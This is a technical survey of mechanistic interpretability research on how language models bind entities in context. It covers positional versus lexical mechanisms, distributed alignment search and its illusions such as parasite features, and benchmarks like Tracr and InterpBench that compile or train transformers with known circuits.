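To separate the two possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source to say that Ann loves cod, which the target doesn't mention. A vector that contained the answer itself would make the model say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would not match anything in the target.

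At the usual layer, Gemma-2-2B relied on the positional mechanism, with its typical imprecision, instead of answering "cod". One layer later, it did answer "cod", so the model can name something absent from the text. In a related test, the researchers left the answer word in the target but stopped the last position from attending to it. The copied vector again produced that word only from the later layer.

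The missing "cod" is less surprising given that the researchers chose the last layer where copying doesn't transfer the finished answer. It is more informative that, at this layer, the model answers "pie" when the target contains that word but doesn't answer "cod" when "cod" is absent. The vector must therefore contain something the model uses to find a word in the text.

The pointer could be an abstract label like a binding ID, or a partial representation of the word "pie" that is too weak to produce the answer but strong enough to guide a search. The test doesn't distinguish between these, because both would fail on "cod". Replacing "pie" in the target with a close synonym might, because a search by meaning could still succeed, while a label specific to the original word should fail.

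### Filler text and wrong answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 500 tokens of filler, made of sentences such as "this is a known fact", between one clause and the next, because real documents don't consist of 20 matching clauses in a row. In Gemma-2-2B on the box task, the balance of mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times as long. Beyond that length, the lexical mechanism weakened, and exact and near-miss positional answers became slightly more common.

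With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. However, the filler contained no competing people or objects, so the experiment tests the effect of length much more than the effect of natural prose. In a separate test, they varied the wording of the clauses in 12 ways, and the results barely changed.

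If models make mistakes because they represent position imprecisely, the wrong answers should often come from neighbouring clauses. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports a mixed result from seven models. An item's place in the list predicted whether the model would answer incorrectly, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but the wrong answers came from neighbouring items no more often than chance. Accuracy was highest on early items and did not rise again towards the end of the list, although the U-shaped pattern of Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicts that it would. The comparison used position alone, so the full mixture might have predicted the wrong answers better.

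### The mixture depends on how the model encodes position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues say their results suggest a universal strategy, but all nine of their models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. Newer designs often change RoPE between layers or leave it out of some.

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same patching test on 22 models. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models with standard RoPE, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism did in all nine models with a mixed design. But the positional shares of the two groups nearly overlapped. The lowest among the standard models was about 37%, in Llama-3.1-8B, and the highest among the mixed models was about 35%, in Command R7B.

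These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined three small networks with the same training settings but different attention designs. For each network, they divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was 0.30 with ordinary RoPE and 0.40 when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens. Removing RoPE from the other half lowered it to 0.14.

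This is good evidence that position encoding affects the mixture, but it comes from only the box task. The lexical mechanism was already dominant in that task with ordinary RoPE, and between 20% and 32% of the answers matched none of the mechanisms.

The mixture also seems to affect performance. Networks without RoPE in those layers did better when a long text contained several facts relevant to a question, but worse when they had to tell apart similar search terms.

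### Correct answers from different mechanisms

Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, and their results suggest that equally accurate networks can use different mechanisms. In their pattern task, the example given to a network follows either the ABA rule ("cat dog cat") or the ABB rule ("cat dog dog"), so the third token in the example has either role A or role B.

To make an ABA example look like ABB, they changed the internal value $z_\ell$ at that token in every layer $\ell$, using the average vectors $\hat e_A$ and $\hat e_B$ for the two roles:

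$$z_\ell\leftarrow z_\ell-\hat e_{A,\ell}+\hat e_{B,\ell}.$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. A high rate means that an abstract role, separate from the token's identity, controls the answer.

The flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero when every token had a fixed role in training, although accuracy stayed close to 100% on prompts that kept those roles. Li and Webb measured the near-zero rate on prompts that reversed the roles, where accuracy also fell in networks with a small vocabulary. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't directly show what the intervention would do on prompts that kept the roles, which the network answered almost perfectly.

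Their other experiments support the same conclusion without this problem. Here they compared networks at the point in training when each first reached 95% accuracy:

| Network | Tokens in the vocabulary | Rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 layers | 50 | 2 | 96% |
| 12 layers | 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 12 layers | 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 12 layers | 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

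The first two networks learned the same task from the same vocabulary and reached the same accuracy, but the intervention controlled only the smaller one. With much more training, the larger network's flip rate rose too, long after its accuracy had levelled off. A researcher therefore can't infer from high accuracy on new prompts which mechanism a network uses, or whether further training will change it.

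Behaviour can still help to distinguish mechanisms if the prompts are chosen well. A network that relies on each token's usual role should fail when the roles are reversed, while one that follows the abstract rule should not. Like the four-clause design, this test uses inputs for which the rival mechanisms should produce different answers. Ordinary test prompts rarely produce different answers, because they resemble the training data on which both mechanisms succeed.

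A low flip rate is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the network may not represent an abstract role at all, or may represent it in a form that the averaged vectors don't capture.

The architecture made much less difference than the data. Li and Webb altered transformers in three ways that might have prevented abstract roles from forming, such as using one set of weights for queries, keys and values, but flip rates were still between 90% and 100%. Multilayer perceptrons matched the transformers on the pattern task, and their flip rate likewise fell as training tied tokens more closely to fixed roles. Li and Webb don't yet know how the perceptrons implement the roles.

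### Training on images

Training on pictures may also change how a model binds words in text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on prompts that describe coloured shapes and assign an item to each shape. For example, a prompt might describe a red circle and a green triangle and assign item A to the circle, and the model would then have to name the item that goes with red. The models learned the task perfectly with up to eight objects, but averaged only 37.2% accuracy on longer lists.

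The researchers then continued training with images of the shapes instead of written descriptions, and later returned to text. After this, average accuracy on the longer text lists was 69.5%. In patching experiments like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the text-only networks relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism, while those trained on images mostly used the lexical mechanism, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic.

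Attention blocking supported the same conclusion. Preventing each shape from attending to its colour had no effect on accuracy in one text-only network, but lowered it by 88 percentage points in a network trained on images. The text-only network had matched positions in the list without ever joining "red" to "circle", whereas the image-trained network had copied the colour into the vector at the shape.

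Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage positional shortcuts because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture. They also considered whether the networks had simply got used to longer inputs, since each image takes up many tokens. Training the text-only networks with meaningless tokens between the objects raised their accuracy on longer lists to 57.5%, but they still relied mostly on position.

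This control doesn't isolate the effect of images. The image-trained networks had already been trained on meaningless tokens, so 57.5% is a fairer baseline than 37.2%. The remaining gain is 12 points, with standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points on the two averages. The image-trained networks also practised naming the shape that went with a colour and the colour that went with a shape, which directly rewards linking the two. None of the four kinds of network in the comparison had this practice without images. The mechanism clearly changed, but the extra task may have caused some of the change.

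Larger models provide some support. Across three generations of Qwen, the versions trained on images had a higher ratio of lexical to positional answers than the text-only versions:

| Generation | Ratio, text only | Ratio, with images | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 30.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 48.2% | 63.5% |

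The accuracy is for a text-only task in which the model has to work out who likes a food and then where that person lives. Qwen3 had the largest change in both measures, but Qwen2's ratio rose more than Qwen2.5's while its accuracy hardly changed. The evidence linking mechanism to accuracy is only suggestive, because it comes from three pairs of models that may also differ in other parts of their training.

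The ratios also conflict with the results of Enouen and Galhotra, who found more positional than lexical answers in the text-only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Both groups adapted the same patching test. The disagreement may arise because Enouen and Galhotra pooled 29 versions of the binding tasks, and the balance varies a lot between tasks.

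## Checking a feature found by a trained search

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors, so they couldn't change the positional, lexical and reflexive information separately. To change only one part of a vector, a researcher first has to find that part, often by training a search. The search adjusts how it divides the hidden state until swapping one part changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts. This is risky because the search optimises the same result that the researcher will later present as evidence.

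### Matching a network to an algorithm

The hypothesis is a small algorithm. For "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the algorithm might find which clause the question is about, store "second" in a variable, and output the name in that clause. Forcing the variable to "first" makes the algorithm output "Pete".

Causal abstraction is the claim that a network and an algorithm respond alike to matching interventions. Here it means that part of the network's hidden state acts like the algorithm's variable. If so, copying that part from a prompt whose question concerns the first clause should make the network answer "Pete", as the algorithm does. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. With only two possible answers, guessing scores 50%.

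The part doesn't have to be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1=x_1\cos20^\circ-x_2\sin20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin20^\circ+x_2\cos20^\circ.$$

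The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The matching algorithm stores each input in its own variable and outputs "true" if both are 1.

With (0, 1) as the target input and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first variable makes the algorithm answer "true". Copying $h_1$ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". The network does encode the variable, but in a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron. If the researcher rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers "true".

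Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues developed, learns such a rotation:

1. Choose the algorithm, the variable, the place in the network and the number of dimensions $k$ that the variable may occupy.
2. Draw many pairs of target and source prompts, and calculate the algorithm's answer after copying the variable.
3. Multiply both hidden states by a matrix $R$, replace the target's first $k$ coordinates with the source's, and rotate back:

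$$h'=R^\top\big[(Rh_{\text{source}})_{1\ldots k},\ (Rh_{\text{target}})_{k+1\ldots d}\big].$$

4. Let the network continue from $h'$, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network's own weights don't change.
5. Measure interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The matrix $R$ is an alignment map. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of the method that also learns $k$, which the researcher chooses in the original.

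A rotation can succeed only if the variable occupies a flat subspace, separate from whatever must stay unchanged. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, can be false. For example, if a network encoded a yes-or-no variable in whether two coordinates have the same sign, no single direction would contain it.

Even a part that scores perfectly may not contain the variable being tested. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace that scored 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". Further analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words, so the model had not yet computed how they were related. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also found that several algorithms can align with the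 same network, so a perfect score does not show that the tested algorithm is the only one that fits.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Any invertible map would do, and a more flexible one could find variables that a rotation misses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

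- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Since a hidden state identifies its input, a flexible map can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and a full record of the input in the others. A swap then combines the source's variable with the target's record. Most of these combinations never occur in an ordinary run, so the map can turn each one into whatever hidden state produces the algorithm's answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the final state into an output.

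Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They used indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name appears again as the giver. They tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and used an invertible neural network as the map.

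This map reached 100% accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest couldn't do the task even after full training. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the experiment counts more strongly against the method than the theorem does.

The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, but non-linear maps showed no such difference.

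### Limiting the map and testing on new names

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. This supports using linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it may also have computed part of the answer itself. A researcher who allows only linear maps will also miss any variable that the model encodes non-linearly.

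Another response is to require that the map generalise. The 100% result came from new test sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained model, where the linear map also scored fairly high. The non-linear map for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names.

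The experiment also shows why a comparison with an untrained model needs a demanding test set. Both models score 100% with shared names, which makes every result look worthless, but their scores differ with new names. This difference means that training gave the hidden states a regular structure that the map can use, though the model may not use it in the same way.

Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding. Researchers had the same debate about probes, over how powerful a classifier can be before it learns the task on its own, and never agreed on an answer.

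### The subspace illusion

A linear map that generalises well can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with a network that has one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The output equals the input, and the third unit carries the signal from one to the other. The first unit, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, is always zero but would affect the output if something changed it.

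Suppose we swap only the component along the diagonal between the first two units, with a target input of 1 and a source input of 5. The target's hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This is a complete success by the standard of interchange interventions, although neither unit normally carries anything to the output. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second unit.

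The researchers found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. Earlier work had traced how the model uses the order of the names and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. But DAS found a direction there that seemed to encode name order. That MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output.

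The table shows how far the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

| What the swap replaced | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
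| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthened the right answer. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to something later in the network, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction there as disconnected if three attention heads known to matter for the task couldn't read it. The direction found in the residual stream worked about equally well without its disconnected part.

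Every direction was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the illusion isn't simple overfitting. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

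The three-unit network gives the first objection some force. A swap along a unit vector $v$ changes the output by

$$(v\cdot w_1)(v\cdot w_2)(x_{\text{source}}-x_{\text{target}}),$$

where $w_1=(1,0,1)$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $w_2=(0,2,1)$ the weights out of them. The swap succeeds whenever the first two factors multiply to 1. They do so for the third unit (1 × 1) and for the diagonal ($1/\sqrt2\times\sqrt2$), as well as for many other directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if one rotated the hidden layer, the diagonal would take the place of the genuine direction.

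The objection seems weaker for GPT-2, where the MLP is a separate component and the residual stream carries the signal past it. Makelov and colleagues consider whether the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They find this implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

### When gender seems to control a verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem that doesn't depend on disconnected or dormant directions. A model may have one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, each with its own ordinary use. A trained search can combine the two into a variable that the model doesn't have, which the paper calls a parasite feature.

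One example is a search for a variable that makes the verb plural after "the woman" and singular after "the man". No competent model of English follows this rule. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 2 for a feminine subject and −2 for a masculine one, and the model doesn't use it to choose the verb. The second is −1 for every singular subject, and the model chooses a plural verb when this coordinate is above zero.

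Swapping the component along the diagonal adds half the sum of the differences between source and target to each of the target's coordinates. If the source is (2, −1) and the target is (−2, −1), the differences are 4 and 0, so the swap adds 2 to each coordinate and produces (0, 1). The verb turns plural, so gender seems to control number.

| Source into target | New state | Verb | Verb under the false rule |
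|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine into masculine | (0, 1) | plural | plural |
| Masculine into feminine | (0, −3) | singular | singular |
| Masculine into masculine | (−2, −1) | singular | singular |
| Feminine into feminine | (2, −1) | singular | plural |

The error is visible in the last row, because swapping between two feminine subjects changes nothing and the model never used a plural verb for them. An ordinary run with no swap would also show this. But these checks find nothing wrong if the model's behaviour already agrees with the algorithm, as it does whenever the model can do the task.

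A general linear map gives the search more freedom than a rotation. It can read the difference between the prompts along one direction, $r$, and write it along another, $w$:

$$h'=h_{\text{target}}+\big[r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})\big]\,w,\qquad r\cdot w=1.$$

In a one-dimensional rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same, so a gender difference of 4 can move the second coordinate by at most 2. A general linear map can amplify the difference by whatever amount is required.

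The added freedom also makes the result harder to detect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that interventions can push hidden states outside their natural range. The state (0, 1) may be outside that range, because no subject in the example has a gender value of 0. But with $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,0.5)$, the same swap produces (2, 1). A test for unnatural states would not flag (2, 1) if plural subjects had a second coordinate of 1, because it would then be the model's normal state for "the women".

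Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always build a parasite feature if three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs, another must reliably steer the output, and the separation must be large enough compared with the spread within each group. Rotations need stricter conditions, mainly that the groups lie far apart compared with the states' usual range along the steering direction. The two-dimensional example meets these stricter conditions. The proof also assumes that the model's ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm, although the stated conditions don't include this.

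The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates, and swapped one of the two. This combined map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences, and swaps between subjects of the same gender were required to change nothing. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping "gender" raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold at the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map raised the odds about 12-fold. Plain rotation, the standard form of DAS, can therefore find some effect even for a rule that makes no sense, such as one that ties verb form to the subject's gender.

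### The carry in two-digit addition

That parasite feature does no harm, because nobody would believe that gender controls number. The other main experiment tested a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark suggests that a model might do this with a carry variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9.

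In the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is", adding the ones digits produces a carry, and the answer is 91. Adding 18 and 11 produces no carry, so copying the carry value from that prompt into the first should make the model answer 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable that could be swapped this way. Sutter and colleagues trained a map slightly more flexible than a rotation on 34,400 pairs of prompts and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. At layer 20, at least 96.6% of the swaps gave the predicted answer.

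By the usual standard, they had found the carry. Four further checks bear on whether the model uses what they found.

### Removing the subspace

If the model depends on a variable, deleting it should damage the model's performance. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state at layer 20, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points.

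The found subspace may matter slightly more than a random one, but the drop in accuracy is tiny compared with what losing the carry should cause. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that never carried from the ones digits would get nearly half of a random set of sums wrong.

The main reason for doubt is that other components can make up for a deleted one, sometimes by becoming active only after the deletion. The model may also keep a second copy of the carry elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the small drop as strong evidence but not proof. A researcher could freeze suspected backup components during the deletion, though this makes the validity condition harder to meet.

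A large drop can also mislead, because the deletion removes the steering direction too, which the model may need for something else. In the gender example, removing the diagonal component from the masculine state (−2, −1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and the verb turns plural. The diagonal then looks necessary for choosing the verb, even though gender doesn't affect the choice. The test is meaningless for the gender task itself, because the model doesn't follow the false rule and so has no performance that the deletion could reduce.

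### Nonsense control tasks

A researcher can also run the same search for a variable that the model should not have. Sutter and colleagues kept the carry as the input but trained the map to change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, which no sensible method of addition does. The search succeeded for all nine numbers, with at least 96.6% accuracy.

They take this as a sign that the ±10 result is a parasite feature too, but the control supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The search would have succeeded whether or not the model used the carry to change the tens digit, so the high score is not evidence for or against a genuine carry variable.

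A test with sentiment gave a similar result. The prompts described a meal or a show with two adjectives, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and the map had to make the kind of noun determine whether the model labeled the prompt positive or negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the kind of noun made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

A failed control is harder to interpret. The model may lack a direction that steers towards the nonsense output, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the real task. A fair control should use the same prompts, map and amount of training as the real search, and its outputs should be about as easy to steer. The researcher must also be right about what counts as nonsense. Grammar makes gender and number a safe choice, but for less familiar behaviour the model might contain a connection that nobody expected.

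### The same search on an untrained model

Running the search on a randomly initialised copy of the model shows how much the map can achieve by itself. On indirect object identification, this check showed that non-linear maps could succeed even when the model was untrained.

Running the search on an untrained copy of the model is much less useful for detecting parasite features, which the search builds from directions the model learned in training. An untrained copy probably has no clean direction for the carry and none that adds 10 to an answer, so the search would fail there and the parasite feature would pass the check. A low score on the untrained model therefore rules out only the possibility that the map alone produces the trained model's high score.

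Randomising one component and leaving the rest trained can be more revealing. When Makelov and colleagues randomised the MLP, its inputs still contained the learned information about name order, and the search still succeeded. The search's success therefore couldn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. The residual stream can't be tested this way because it has no weights of its own to randomise.

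### Mapping outputs across the subspace

The most direct way to look for a parasite feature is to move hidden states to many points in the subspace the search found and record the output at each. In the two-dimensional gender example, the model produces singular verbs below a horizontal boundary at zero and plural verbs above it. The masculine and feminine prompts sit side by side below the boundary. Gender varies parallel to the boundary, so natural differences in gender don't move a prompt across it.

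Sutter and colleagues found this arrangement in both main experiments. The two groups of prompts separated along one diagonal, the output changed along the other, and all the prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form, as they should if the model uses the variable.

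Such a map is practical in two dimensions but much less so in a fifty-dimensional subspace. It also includes points that no prompt produces, and interpreting it takes some judgement because real boundaries may be less tidy than these.

The check also can't settle what it means for two directions to be unrelated. Sutter and colleagues don't define the term formally, but they give two signs of it: the directions concern unrelated features of the data, or moving along one doesn't affect the outputs controlled by the other. Gender and verb number show the first sign, but the carry and the tens digit don't, because arithmetic connects them. The case against the carry feature therefore depends on the output map together with the deletion and the nonsense controls. These make it likely that Llama doesn't store its carry in this subspace. The model could still have a carry variable elsewhere, or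 in a form that no linear map can find.

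## Comparing the three methods where the mechanism is known

Nobody can look up the correct mechanism in a trained language model. If someone has built the mechanism, though, a researcher can compare a method's result with the correct answer, and the simplest such test doesn't need a neural network.

### Two programs with identical masking results

Suppose two small programs answer the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The positional program finds the clause containing the food that the question asks about, stores that clause's number, and outputs the name in the clause with that number. The lexical program stores the food, then finds the clause that contains it and outputs the name there. A program that can't find a word it needs gives no answer.

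Let the output be 1 if the program answers "Ann" and 0 otherwise. Both programs return 1 only if "Ann" and both mentions of "pie" are visible. The other words make no difference, so only eight masks matter, and seven of them give 0. Every method that works from masked outputs then gives the same result for both programs:

| Measure | Result for either program |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 for each of the three tokens |
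| Shapley value | 1/3 for each token |
| Möbius interactions | A single one, of size 1, among all three tokens |
| Fourier coefficients | Eight, each 1/8 or −1/8 |

The three tokens have equal Shapley values because the output changes only when the last of them appears, and each appears last in a third of the orders.

An interchange intervention on the stored variable can separate the programs. These are the answers to the original prompt with two different source prompts:

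| Source prompt | Positional program | Lexical program | A program that stores the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" | Pete | Ann | Ann |
| "Sue loves pie, Tom loves jam. Who loves jam?" | Ann | Pete | Tom |

The first source prompt reverses the clauses, so the positional program's variable changes from "second" to "first" and the program answers "Pete". The lexical program's variable is "pie" in both runs, so it still answers "Ann". It would also answer "Ann" if the variable had no effect, but the second source prompt shows that the program does use it.

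Masking can't distinguish these programs, however many masks the analyst tries. Rewording the prompt can't either, as long as each food occurs only once in the list, because the programs then always give the same answer. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance among the axioms for comparing attribution methods. It requires that models which compute the same function get the same scores. This is reasonable for a method that describes how the output depends on the input, but it means the scores can't show which program is running.

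The example also shows that the number of interactions depends on the basis, the set of terms used to write the function. The function has one interaction in the Möbius basis, which accounts for the whole function, and four in the Fourier basis, three pairs and a triple. Each of the seven Fourier coefficients other than the mean accounts for a seventh of the variance, so the three single-token terms together account for 43% of it and the triple for only 14%. If a prompt repeats an instruction three times and any one copy is enough, the function has seven Möbius terms but only one OR term. Anyone who claims that a model uses "few interactions" therefore has to say which basis they used.

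### Shortcuts planted in training data

In early tests, researchers created known answers by changing the training data. For image classifiers, they made a picture's background predict its label, or reassigned labels to create a similar pattern, then checked whether attribution methods highlighted the planted cue. Bastings and colleagues used planted shortcuts to test attribution methods on text classifiers.

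For example, a tester could add a meaningless word to every positive film review and train a model on the reviews. The tester should then add the word to negative reviews to check whether it changes the prediction. If it does, a good attribution method should give the word a high score. They could test interaction methods in the same way by making the label depend on two words appearing together.

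Planting a shortcut in a model gives a known explanation for only part of the model, as Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tracr*. The tester knows that the planted word matters, but not how the network detects it or what else the network uses. Planted shortcuts are therefore much better suited to testing token attribution than to studying binding.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

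Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets directions in the residual stream that nothing else uses.

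One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the running fraction. Researchers know where each variable is, so they can check whether a probe, an attribution method or a trained search finds it.

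These networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only this matrix to make the compressed network match the original at every layer and in its output.

The letter-counting network worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorted numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy when compressed, but its layers no longer matched the original's, and their average cosine similarity was about 0.8. The original gave each possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. A little training changed how a network represented a variable without affecting its accuracy, so the program no longer exactly described the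 network.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

To get realistic weights in models whose mechanism is known, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers for *InterpBench*, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified account of indirect object identification. Each has a known circuit, meaning the subset of components and connections that produces the behaviour.

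The training uses interchange interventions. Let $N$ be the network, $P$ the program, $b$ and $s$ two inputs, and $y_b$ the right answer for $b$. In essence, training minimises

$$\sum_{b,s}\Big[\ell\big(N_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,P_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(N_{U\leftarrow s}(b),\,y_b\big)+\ell\big(N(b),\,y_b\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error. $V$ is a component that stands for one of the program's variables. When its value comes from $s$, the network must answer as the program would after the same swap. $U$ is a component outside the circuit, and swapping it must leave the answer correct. The last term rewards ordinary correct answers.

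An earlier method lacked the middle term, and components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. With that term included, the 16 main models gave the required answer after every kind of swap on the validation data. Their weight distributions were also much closer than Tracr's to those of ordinarily trained networks.

The circuit is known only for certain interventions, though. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average values, only those in the circuit affected the output, but when they set components to zero, some components outside the circuit affected it too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

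On these models, the circuit-finding method Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. An earlier comparison that relied partly on circuits traced by hand had found little difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, but it did not beat a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

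The simpler gradient method may have failed partly because the built models had very small gradients, possibly as a result of training them until they passed every swap. A method can therefore do badly on these models for a reason that doesn't apply to an ordinary language model.

The benchmark also contains fewer distinct tests than its size suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, needed unrelated cases so they could train on some and test on others. They excluded 48 of the 84 program-based models they considered because the circuits in those models duplicated the circuits in eight other models. They also tried to add 30 new cases, but 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program took too long to compile.

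Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits, then used it to predict the circuits of 16 unseen ones. Its median AUROC was 0.946, meaning that in the typical model, a connection in the circuit scored higher than one outside it about 95% of the time. When neighbouring connections exchanged no information, the median was still 0.926, so most of the success came from each connection's own features. Another method, which needs no known circuits for training, scored 0.950.

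A method can find the right circuit without finding the right mechanism, because a positional and a lexical network could use the same attention heads and differ only in what those heads pass on. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can explain what each part of a circuit does. Its benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 annotated components, whose roles come from the original programs.

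### Text with known concepts

Another kind of test controls the text and leaves the language model unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 383,000 training sentences from a grammar that fixed each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often to test whether a method could still distinguish them.

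One study tested probes and sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. Probes, which use labels, recovered the known concepts best. Most methods got worse once the correlation between two concepts rose above 0.5.

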